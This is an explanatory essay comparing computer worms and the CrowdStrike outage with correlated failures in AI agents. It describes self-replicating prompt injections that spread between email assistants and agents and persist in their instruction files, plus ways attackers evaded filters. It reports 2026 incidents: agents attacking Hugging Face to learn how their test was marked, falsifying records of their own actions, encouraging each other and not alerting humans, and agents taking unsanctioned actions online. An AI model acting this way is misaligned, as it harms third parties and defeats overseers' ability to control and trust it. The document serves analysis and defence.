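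The equation has no threshold below which a worm dies out, such as the 40 percent figure that Geer had cited from simulations, because it assumes that nobody repairs anything. Suppose instead that owners clean machines at a rate d, after which the machines can catch the worm again. The equation becomes

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − d·i,

and a small outbreak grows only if b is greater than d. To stop Slammer this way, owners would have had to clean each machine within 14 seconds of infection on average. With half the population they would have had 29 seconds. Diversity therefore made no practical difference to a worm of this speed, but it can be decisive against a slow one, where b and d are close together.

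The scan rate can matter more to a worm's speed than the number of machines with the flaw. Code Red infected over 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, nearly five times as many as Slammer, but its population doubled only every 37 minutes. Putting Code Red's machine count and doubling time into the equation gives about 4 scans a second from each machine, a thousandth of Slammer's rate. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply or a timeout, while Slammer sent its packet without waiting for a reply.

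### Witty, and patches that come too late

The Witty worm of 19 March 2004 infected machines running firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), a far smaller firm than the dominant software company whose product Slammer exploited. Several ISS products shared a module for analysing network traffic. It treated any packet from a certain port as a message from a chat server, and a buffer overflow in the code that read these messages let a single packet take over the machine.

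Shannon and Moore estimate that the Witty worm infected at most about 12,000 computers and reached most of the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes. Each infected machine sent 20,000 packets, overwrote a randomly chosen part of its own hard disk, and repeated both steps until it crashed or someone restarted it. After twelve hours, half the infected machines had stopped sending packets, which Shannon and Moore believe was mainly because the worm had destroyed them. They conclude that a worm can rapidly compromise machines "even in niches without a software monopoly".

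The equation gives nearly the same time. At the peak, an infected machine sent about 970 packets a second on average. With V at 12,000, b is 0.0027 per second and the doubling time is a little over 4 minutes. Witty had infected 160 machines after 30 seconds, and the equation predicts that it would take 40 minutes to reach 90 percent from there, compared with 71 minutes from a single machine.

| Worm | Machines infected | Scans per second from each machine | Doubling time |
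|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 359,000 | About 4 (calculated) | 37 minutes |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | About 4,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| Witty (2004) | At most about 12,000 | About 970 at the peak | About 4 minutes (calculated) |

Researchers disagree about how Witty spread so quickly at the start. Random scanning from one machine could hardly have found 110 victims in the first 10 seconds, so Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker had a prepared list of targets or already controlled some of them. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) offers another explanation. A machine that monitors a network reads packets addressed to other computers, so a worm can infect it by sending a packet to any address it monitors. By Errata's estimate, the US Department of Defense owned 20 percent of all addresses and had such products watching around 10 percent, so one of the first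 random packets would have infected a military system. If that is right, the number of vulnerable machines understates their exposure, which depended on the share of addresses they were monitoring. An AI agent that reads every message in a busy shared channel is exposed in the same way.

Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analyzed Witty, told eWeek that it could have spread as fast as Slammer on a more widely used platform. The platform's small market share, which meant a lower V in the equation, slowed Witty down, but not enough to give users time to respond.

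Patching failed against Slammer and Witty for different reasons. Slammer's victims had six months to install Microsoft's patch. WannaCry, which demanded ransoms from its victims in 2017, likewise hit machines that lacked an already released patch. Witty's victims were more careful, since all of them had installed security software, but the worm struck one day after the flaw was made public and ISS released corrected versions. Shannon and Moore wrote that the patch model "has failed spectacularly" and that security should not depend on users at all. Automatic updates from the software's maker would have helped in all three cases, although a faulty update can spread by the same route.

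Slammer and Witty each carried a single attack on one company's software, so anyone running a different product was safe from them. Worms that use AI may weaken that protection. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) points out that even worms with several attacks carry a fixed set, chosen when their makers built them. The researchers built a worm that runs a language model to work out a new attack for each target, and tested it in a contained virtual network. If such worms work outside the laboratory, V would include machines of many kinds, each with a different flaw, and a mixed network would slow the worm much less.

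### Text that copies itself

An attack on an AI agent may not require a programming error. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in an email, a document or a web page, and a model that reads it may follow it. A self-replicating prompt also tells the model to repeat the prompt in its output. If another agent reads that output and repeats the prompt too, it spreads from agent to agent as a worm spreads between machines.

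In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested a worm they named Morris-II on email assistants. Before the assistant drafts a message, it searches the user's stored mail and gives the model the most relevant emails as background, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email carrying the worm stays in the store until a search retrieves it. The model then copies the worm's text into the draft, along with private details from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant stores the message, and the process repeats with no further action by the attacker.

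The experiment used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose mail is a public research dataset. Cohen and colleagues planted the hostile email in each employee's collection and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. When the model answered an email or expanded a user's draft with 20 stored emails as context, about one draft in five spread the hostile text and leaked private data. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line alone, because the search found the hostile email less often.

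The researchers also passed the text along chains of 20 mailboxes. The text and its harmful effect survived more than 90 percent of the time up to the eleventh step, but the rate fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the twentieth. The result depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the text intact nearly every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was down to 64 percent at the last step.

The researchers did all of this in a laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves. A user who read the draft before sending it could also see the copied text. The later conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each affected assistant compromises 20 others within one to three days. If each did so at an even pace, the number affected would double every 50 minutes to two and a half hours. That is no faster than Code Red, and it would leave people some time to react.

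*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that talk to each other directly. In one experiment, the agents worked in sequence, all running on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an outside document, and each of the others worked on the previous agent's output. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary prompt injection rarely got past the second agent, and only self-replicating text reached further. The self-replicating text succeeded about 20 percent less often than when every agent saw the whole conversation, because a single agent that failed to pass it on stopped the spread.

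In another experiment, 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs, and one of them started with the hostile text. The number of affected agents followed the same S-shaped curve as a worm's spread. Each agent had one partner per turn, so that number could at most double each turn. The text therefore needed at least four turns to affect a whole town of 10 and six to affect a town of 50. It took 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 in the town of 50.

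A larger simulation, *Agent Smith* (2024), used an altered image instead of text. The agents chatted in pairs and kept albums of images they had seen. When 1,024 of one million agents started with the image, almost all were affected before the 32nd round. That corresponds to the number of affected agents doubling about every two rounds. Starting with a smaller share of affected agents slowed the spread but did not prevent it.

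### Tests on agents that people use

Researchers have since tested agent software that people actually use. OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services, had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. Their text caused an agent to copy that text into the files of standing instructions it loads at every start. The agent then followed the text in each new session and passed it to any agents it encountered.

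The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five language models, and in 82 percent of the trials in which it travelled through the marketplace where users share add-on skills for their agents. It spread through chains of up to five agents, weakening mainly because the models garbled the text when they rewrote it. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately written program, with comparable results. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what the agent can access, stopped the attack completely, but the controls that could stop it from spreading were not turned on in any of the public configurations the researchers examined.

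The five models differed greatly in how well they resisted the worm, but its spread did not depend on their being the same. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another worm that crosses between agent programs with different code through files that agents save and later reload. The victims in these cases share a design in which a model treats text from strangers as possible instructions and can write to its own memory. The vulnerable population in the equation may therefore be much larger than the number of copies of one model.

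*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-based incidents, classifies three of them as AI worms. One is AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris-II as evidence of "feasibility, not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". Rates of spread on a test network may not hold among real users, who delete messages, edit drafts and often write to people without AI assistants.

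### Which terms of the equation have a counterpart

For agents, the version of the equation with repair is the better starting point. Let m be the number of messages a day that an affected agent sends to agents with the same weakness, and p the chance that one such message turns the recipient into a new sender. Then b is mp. Let L be the average number of days an agent keeps the text, so that d is 1/L. At the start of an outbreak, each affected agent produces

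R = m·p·L

others, and the text spreads only if R is above 1. Even then it does not reach everyone, since agents also lose the text, and the affected share settles at 1 − 1/R.

Prompts spread through contact between agents instead of by scanning. A post on the Security Incidents mailing list noted that every machine vulnerable to Code Red could reach every other one. An email assistant, by contrast, reaches only its user's correspondents, who mostly write to one another, so after a few steps many messages go to assistants that already have the prompt. The prompt should therefore spread more slowly than the equation predicts. Shared channels and add-on marketplaces reduce this slowdown by connecting agents whose owners have never met. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which studies agents that trade in financial markets, lists two more routes: agents read records that other agents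 write, and people copy one agent's output to places where other agents will read it.

Slammer infected every vulnerable database it reached, but an AI agent may ignore a hostile text today and obey it tomorrow, because its output is partly random and the surrounding conversation has changed. If each exposure had an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten exposures would succeed 89 percent of the time. A patch made a database immune to Slammer, but according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, agent worms exploit instruction-following, the feature that makes agents useful, "so no patch removes the vulnerability".

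Developers can still reduce p. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four defences in the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. If the same proportional reduction applied to self-replicating text, an agent that would otherwise have infected five others would infect 0.7 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

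A prompt spreads only if an agent obeys it and copies it well enough for the next agent to obey. Lee and Tiwari found that when attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored them, whereas GPT-3.5 more often obeyed in part and made mistakes in carrying out the task. A more capable model may therefore be harder to deceive but more dangerous once deceived. Computers, by contrast, copied Slammer's 376-byte program exactly. Still, imperfect copying protects less than it appears to. If each agent affected 20 new ones, as in Cohen's later test, five steps would reach 3.2 million agents, assuming no overlap between the groups.

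Memory sets L, and it can determine whether there is an outbreak at all. The agents in Lee and Tiwari's town recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model rated them. GPT-4o rated the hostile text 1.94 out of 10, so the agents recalled other memories instead, and the outbreak ended after three turns. It spread throughout the town only when the text also tricked the model into rating it 10. *AgentWorm* persisted through files that its victims reload at every start. Restarting one of these agents therefore runs the hostile text again, whereas restarting a machine cleared Slammer from memory, although the worm could return minutes later.

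Self-replicating text may be easier to filter than Slammer was, at least among copies that run on one company's servers. In 2003 thousands of separate sites had to set their own filters, whereas a company that hosts a model could check the text entering and leaving every copy in one place. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's output with its input and raises an alarm when too much of the input reappears in the output. In their main test it caught every self-replicating email and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of ordinary drafts. At that rate, a service that writes a million ordinary drafts a day would get about 15,000 false alarms daily.

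Filtering text is harder than filtering Slammer, whose packets all went to one port that hardly any critical traffic used. Attackers can reword a text, and Cohen and colleagues did not test their filter against attackers who knew how it worked. One of Lee and Tiwari's defences puts a special symbol between words that come from other agents. It blocked every attack until they changed the hostile text to get around it, after which 76 percent of attacks succeeded. The defence again blocked every attack when they combined it with a label showing which agent had written each message, but they tried only attacks written by hand.

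An imperfect filter can end an outbreak if agents also delete stored emails quickly. Suppose each infected assistant sends 20 hostile emails a day to users of similar assistants, a fifth of them succeed, and assistants store emails for 30 days. R, the number of assistants that each infected one goes on to infect, is then 120. A filter that stops 95 percent of the hostile emails lowers R to 6, so the outbreak continues. Storing emails for only 3 days lowers R to 12 without the filter and to 0.6 with it, at which point the outbreak dies out. Halving the number of similar assistants would also halve R. A reduction of that size would not have stopped Slammer, but it would stop an outbreak in which R was 1.5.

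This central protection doesn't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Each of them has to install a filter, just as each owner of SQL Server had to install Microsoft's patch.

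## How the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million machines

Automatic updates remove the delay that left Slammer's victims exposed, because the software's maker installs the fix itself. They also let one company change millions of machines within minutes. CrowdStrike's Falcon product watches business computers for signs of an attack, using a program called a sensor on each machine. On 19 July 2024, an automatic update meant to improve the sensor's detection crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most of the evidence about the cause comes from CrowdStrike, and Microsoft has independently confirmed part of it.

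### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike updates its Falcon sensor in two ways. A sensor release replaces the program, while a content update sends the installed program new data or settings without changing its code. The data describe suspicious behaviour to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional subcommittee that the company sends out content updates 10 to 12 times a day, as CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports.

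CrowdStrike protected customers from a bad sensor release much more carefully than from bad content. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new release went through automated and manual tests. CrowdStrike then used a staged rollout, sending the release to its own computers first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and widening it only if no fault appeared. Customers could also keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind.

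After an automatic check, CrowdStrike sent content updates to connected sensors all at once, and customers had no version setting to delay them. CrowdStrike stresses that content is configuration data and "is not code or a kernel driver". This is accurate, but a program can crash on data it misreads, and Falcon read its content in the kernel, the most sensitive part of Windows.

### Twenty values for 21 fields

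On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its Windows sensor. It added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The feature worked like a blank form that CrowdStrike's engineers would copy and fill in to describe one suspicious pattern. A content update would carry the completed forms to the sensors in a file numbered 291. When Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor gathered facts about the event and compared them with each completed form.

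The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to this mismatch.

For almost five months the mismatch did no harm, because every completed form had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches any value, like an asterisk in a file search, so sensors did not have to check that field and never tried to read its missing value.

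CrowdStrike ran a stress test on 5 March and sent out the first completed form the same day. It sent three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked as intended. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent another two. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) says the update targeted named pipes that common attack tools had recently begun to use. One of the new forms was the first to require a particular value in field 21.

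### From a missing value to a blue screen

The sensor stored its 20 values as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To check field 21, it read the memory just past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read) and treated the contents as another address. CrowdStrike's published crash record shows that this memory held the start of the record describing the first of the 20 values. Those contents were not a valid address, so trying to read text from there caused a memory error.

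Before using an address, the code checked that it wasn't zero, which usually marks an empty entry. The stray value wasn't zero, so it passed the check. A bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, would have stopped the read, but the code had none.

In most programs, an error like this closes the program and leaves the computer running. Falcon's error occurred in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode. Geller reports in Cybersecurity Dive that Windows can shut down a failed user-mode program and start it again without a reboot. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot be restarted this way after it fails. Windows therefore stopped the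 whole machine and displayed its blue error screen.

CrowdStrike had designed its content-reading component to recover from bad files. But according to a standard Windows message in the crash record, a program's usual error handling cannot catch this kind of memory fault.

Security companies put software in the kernel because there it can see activity across the whole machine and start before most malicious programs do. It is also harder for an intruder to switch off, even one with administrator rights, and it may run faster. According to Microsoft, vendors trade resilience for these advantages.

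Microsoft examined crash reports from customers and confirmed that Falcon's kernel driver had made an out-of-bounds read. It also found file 291 on the crashed systems but did not determine how the file had led to the bad read. The account of 20 values and 21 fields therefore comes from CrowdStrike alone, though the published crash record supports it, showing 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

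Microsoft and CrowdStrike each published a crash record from a different machine. The two machines had loaded the driver at different memory addresses and apparently ran different builds of Windows, but both crashed at the same instruction in the driver. Differences like these had led Ranum to doubt that Windows computers were alike enough to fail together. The differences did not prevent the crashes because both machines ran the same faulty code.

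### Why every check missed the fault

CrowdStrike's build process did not compare the number of values in the code with the number of fields in the definition. A program can make this comparison instantly, and CrowdStrike had one working within eight days of the outage.

The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, with data chosen by hand and a wildcard in field 21 every time. The stress test of 5 March had the same gap for a different reason. It used a form designed to match any possible value, so that testers could see how the feature affected the rest of the system. Such a form never makes the sensor look up a particular value.

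The Content Validator, the automatic check on each new content file, compared the completed forms with the definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so a form with a real value in field 21 passed. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error. The danger lay in the code that would read the forms, so the validator should have checked them against that code. The engineers' editing screen took its fields from the same definition, so its agreement with the validator was little evidence that a form was safe.

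Microsoft's certification programme didn't catch the fault either. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor release for extensive tests, which use the content files current at that time, so a file written months later never goes through them.

These safeguards also had a common-cause failure, because none of them put a real value in field 21 and ran the code that would read it. Another check with the same gap would not have helped.

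A bounds check and a staged rollout would each have limited the damage, even if no one had suspected a problem with field 21. The bounds check would have prevented the out-of-bounds read, whatever had caused the mismatch. A staged rollout would have crashed the first group of machines and spared most of the others. If that group had contained 1 percent of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed.

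### What the clean record was worth

CrowdStrike says it decided to release the July update based on the tests from March, the checks in the validator and the success of the earlier content updates. None of these involved reading a real value in field 21.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the earlier successes could prove. Let F mean that the sensor has the flaw and R be its clean record up to July. The rule is

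odds of F after seeing R = odds of F before × P(R given F) / P(R given no F).

While field 21 holds a wildcard, a sensor with the flaw behaves the same as one without it. A crash-free record is therefore equally probable with or without the flaw, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds do not change. Even if a million computers had run the flawed version from 5 March to 19 July, accumulating 136 million machine-days without a crash from this cause, the ratio would still be 1.

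The feature's record was also short, with only four earlier content updates. If each had been a fair test, with an independent one-in-two chance of crashing the machines, all four would still have succeeded about 6 percent of the time. Four successes are therefore weak grounds for sending a fifth update to every machine at once, even if it resembles the others.

The earlier successes showed that the feature could detect suspicious pipes and that forms with a wildcard in field 21 were safe. CrowdStrike mistakenly relied on that evidence for a form without a wildcard in that field.

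Engineers could have listed the untested conditions in this case. The form had 21 fields, and CrowdStrike now tests each of them with something other than a wildcard, which requires at most 21 tests. Testing every combination of wildcards and real values would require about 2.1 million. A language model accepts free text, so its developers cannot list even the individual conditions to test. Millions of good answers are no evidence about a kind of input that no copy has received.

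### Who crashed and who escaped

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Windows computers running version 7.11 or later of the sensor were at risk if they received the file during that time. They crashed when Windows next notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe. Ordinary programs also use these pipes, so a computer could crash without being attacked.

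Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but did not explain how the company had arrived at the figure. Microsoft later said it had received crash reports from only some of the affected devices, because not every customer shares them and it collects only a sample. If the estimate is right, the file reached an average of about 109,000 of these machines a minute.

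Macs and Linux computers were unaffected because their versions of Falcon don't use file 291. An organisation with Falcon on both Windows and Linux servers therefore kept its Linux servers running, even though both relied on the same security supplier. This supports the case for running a second operating system as protection against faults that stop a machine.

Computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were also unaffected. The release came just after midnight in New York and at about five in the morning in London, so many office computers in America and Europe were probably switched off, while systems that run day and night were exposed. Customers who had chosen to stay one or two sensor versions behind were safe only if their version was older than 7.11.

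The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed on any operating system's market share would not have directly addressed this failure, since less than 1 percent of Windows machines crashed. Microsoft said the economic and social effects were broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers are enterprises that run critical services. The outage is therefore a strong example of the condition that copies must be used where their failure matters. For a program used mainly by large organisations, its share of the world's computers is the wrong measure of exposure.

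### A worm without an attacker

Each sensor downloaded the update from CrowdStrike's servers, whereas the Slammer worm had to guess addresses to find machines to infect.

A simple model shows the difference this makes. Suppose each connected machine fetches new content at an average rate c, at random moments. After time t, the share of machines with the faulty file is

1 − e^(−ct).

The formula does not include the number of machines. If half of CrowdStrike's customers had used another product, half as many machines would have crashed, but they would have crashed just as quickly. Halving the number of machines vulnerable to the Slammer worm would also have halved the speed at which it spread. A variety of products therefore limits the damage from a bad update but does not give anyone more time to react.

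In this model, if machines fetch content every half hour on average, 93 percent of those connected have the file after 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file after 10 minutes would have limited the share to 28 percent.

Slammer also had to break into each machine, whereas Falcon's sensors accepted the update because they could verify its source. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), a sensor confirms that it is connected to a genuine CrowdStrike server. It then computes a checksum, a number derived from the file's contents, to make sure that nobody altered the file on the way. These checks keep out an attacker's files, but they were never meant to test whether a file's contents were safe. The faulty update passed them because it came unaltered from CrowdStrike.

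CrowdStrike says that the outage was not a cyberattack and that an attacker could not have used the bug to take control of a machine. After a published report disputed the second claim, CrowdStrike's security team and two outside companies examined it. As with the Witty worm, the victims were people who had installed security software, and in this case being connected and up to date put them at risk.

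The central channel did make the spread easier to stop. CrowdStrike ended it by reverting the update on its own servers, while thousands of sites had to filter Slammer separately. But the reversal protected only the machines that had not yet received the file, and many of the others needed manual repair.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's report of 6 August 2024 lists a fix for each gap. Some were already working by then, and others had a planned date.

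| Gap | Fix | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of values with the number of fields | A check whenever CrowdStrike builds a sensor release | In use from 27 July |
| The code had no bounds check | A bounds check, and a check that the list has the length the content requires | Added on 25 July; general release to customers planned by 9 August |
| The code supplied 20 values | It supplies 21 | General release planned by 9 August |
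| The validator compared forms only with the definition | It allows only a wildcard in field 21, and will reject forms that use more values than the code supplies | Wildcard rule in place by 6 August; the rest planned by 19 August |
| Tests had only wildcards in field 21 | Tests with something other than a wildcard in every field, and a test of every new completed form | In place by 6 August |
| Content went to everyone at once | Staged rollout, with more control for customers over when they receive content | In place by 6 August |

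The new build check also showed that no other form, on any operating system, had the wrong number of values, but it did not rule out other kinds of error.

CrowdStrike made further changes over the next year. Its *One Year Later* (2025) says that the company's sensors can now detect repeated crashes and move a machine into safe mode without human help. Customers can set different content schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or lock a machine to one version of the content. These improvements are described by CrowdStrike itself, and how well they work will become clear only when another faulty file gets through its tests.

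Letting customers choose when to update also creates a problem. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) describes those who take new content first as essentially guinea pigs for everyone else. Careful customers will prefer to wait, but if every customer waits the same number of days, nobody finds a fault early and it reaches all of them at once. Waiting is also risky, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out. The July update was aimed at attacks already under way, so a customer who delayed it by a day would have spent that day without the new detection.

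### Moving security software out of the kernel

Eight days after the outage, Microsoft recommended a different design for security products. A small component in the kernel would collect data and block attacks, while the rest of the product, including the part that interprets content files, would run in user mode. Under that design, the bad read would probably have crashed the security program but not the computer. Microsoft sells a competing product, Defender, but acknowledged that its own products also use kernel drivers.

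Microsoft then tightened its rules for the security companies in its partner programme. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that the companies must release updates gradually and monitor the results, and that some would soon receive a private preview of the new Windows endpoint security platform.

Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows watches activity in areas such as files, running programs and the registry (its database of settings). It notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can block activity it identifies as harmful. Windows has built-in ways to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

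Security companies have only begun to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to have a first product on it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's target for Falcon was the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft expected to have only a preview version of Defender ready that quarter.

CrowdStrike does not intend to leave the kernel entirely. In 2025 it argued that kernel access "remains critical" because attackers operate there too, and in Microsoft's 2026 announcement it described the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned security drivers from the kernel. In late 2026, the defences against a repeat of July 2024 were therefore mainly those CrowdStrike had added itself, especially the bounds check and the staged release of content.

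Moving to user mode changes the effects of a fault more than its likelihood. IlSoftware.it notes that a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule. A rule that blocked a hospital's records program on every computer would stop work even if Windows kept running. The new platform also makes detection depend more on one central component of Windows. If most security companies come to rely on that component, a flaw in it could affect all their products at once, even at organisations that deliberately bought from two suppliers.

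## How alike copies of one AI model are when they fail

Every affected Falcon sensor handled the faulty file the same way, as copies of a program normally do. Copies of an AI model have at least as much in common, since they share weights and, inside one company, often tools and internal services. But they act less uniformly because their instructions, conversations and random draws differ, as does the time the operator lets them work. Two copies may read the same text and one behave well while the other behaves badly.

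### Constant faults, triggered faults and tendencies

A fault shared by every copy can take three forms. A constant fault appears in every run. A triggered fault appears whenever a copy receives a particular input, and only then. A tendency appears in some fraction of runs, even when the input is the same.

The CrowdStrike flaw was a triggered fault, set off by the first form with a real value in field 21.

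| Fault | What 10,000 copies do | What it takes to find it in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All of them fail on every run | One run |
| Triggered | None fails until the trigger arrives, then every copy that receives it fails | A test that contains the trigger |
| Tendency, at 1 run in 1,000 | About 10 fail each time all the copies run once | Many runs: 1,000 of them would still miss it 37 percent of the time |

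How often a model fails can also depend on conditions. A model might break its rules in one run in 1,000 on ordinary work and in one run in three when its task is impossible. If many copies get an impossible task at once, the task acts as a common trigger, but only some of the copies fail.

Some faults in language models are close to the triggered kind. In the rating experiment described earlier, some models rated items so consistently across runs that an item that misled one run would probably mislead the others. Some models also passed on self-replicating text nearly every time they encountered it. The 2026 incidents, in which agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, look more like tendencies that depend heavily on conditions.

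### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

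Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

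Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so they were about 47 times as likely to come up there as the other tasks. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to take part the longer they worked on a task.

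The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would mark the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the marking system, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

Some similarities between the agents cannot have come from copying. One group set up a message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about the earlier board. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without contact. At least three seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before another agent's technique spread. These coincidences are better evidence of the shared weights' influence than the size of the attack is. They aren't conclusive, because the agents also had similar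 tasks and the same tools, and a different model might have found the same openings.

Other agents behaved differently. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a fourth objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

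The most consistent fault was failing to alert a human. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, others that they had no one to report to. An automated search of such long transcripts could have missed a few cases, but hardly enough to change the overall result.

OpenAI traces the conduct to training. Over the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated on tasks and probed off-limits parts of their environment. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Every copy started with the resulting weights, and so with the same tendency.

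### Why 700 out of 1,200 is not a correlation

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. Of the 1,200 that used the board, 58 percent joined. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined. Of all the agents OpenAI launched, no more than about 3.5 percent joined, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The 1,200 were not a random sample, since agents usually found the board after getting stuck on an impossible task.

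The agents also influenced one another. About 20 percent of those on the board were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose above 90 percent. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Communication between copies can greatly increase the number that fail together. Suppose an agent working alone would attack in one run out of 1,000. Among 533 isolated agents, the chance that at least one attacks is about 41 percent, and when that happens, usually only one or two do. If the agents can talk and 90 percent of them follow the first one to succeed, the chance of any attack is still about 41 percent, but about 480 agents take part. An observer who saw only the final count might conclude that nearly every copy was disposed to attack,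 even though an isolated copy would do so in only 0.1 percent of runs.

Failures are strongly correlated in the fleet whose copies communicate, mostly because of the channel between them. Closing the channel would remove that part of the correlation without changing the model's weights. Estimating an error correlation also takes many occasions, and the July 2026 attack was only one.

Still, the agents' similarity may have made the channel work better. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same or similar models with similar tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents, and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work separately.

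### The UK institute's runs

Separate runs mostly avoid the problem of influence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced models this way. On 28 July 2026 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that an investigation found 10 of 122 runs in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

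Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2 percent, contained at least one of these actions, but this is not the rate for any one model, because it pools models that behaved differently. The actions were also clustered. If the 19 actions had been spread at random across the 122 runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. The mixture of models may explain part of this clustering, and an agent that has overstepped once may also be more likely to do so again in the same run.

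AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions of the runs as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up. His comment is fair about the cause, but most of the runs involved no such action, so the conditions alone did not determine the outcome.

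AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, again with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

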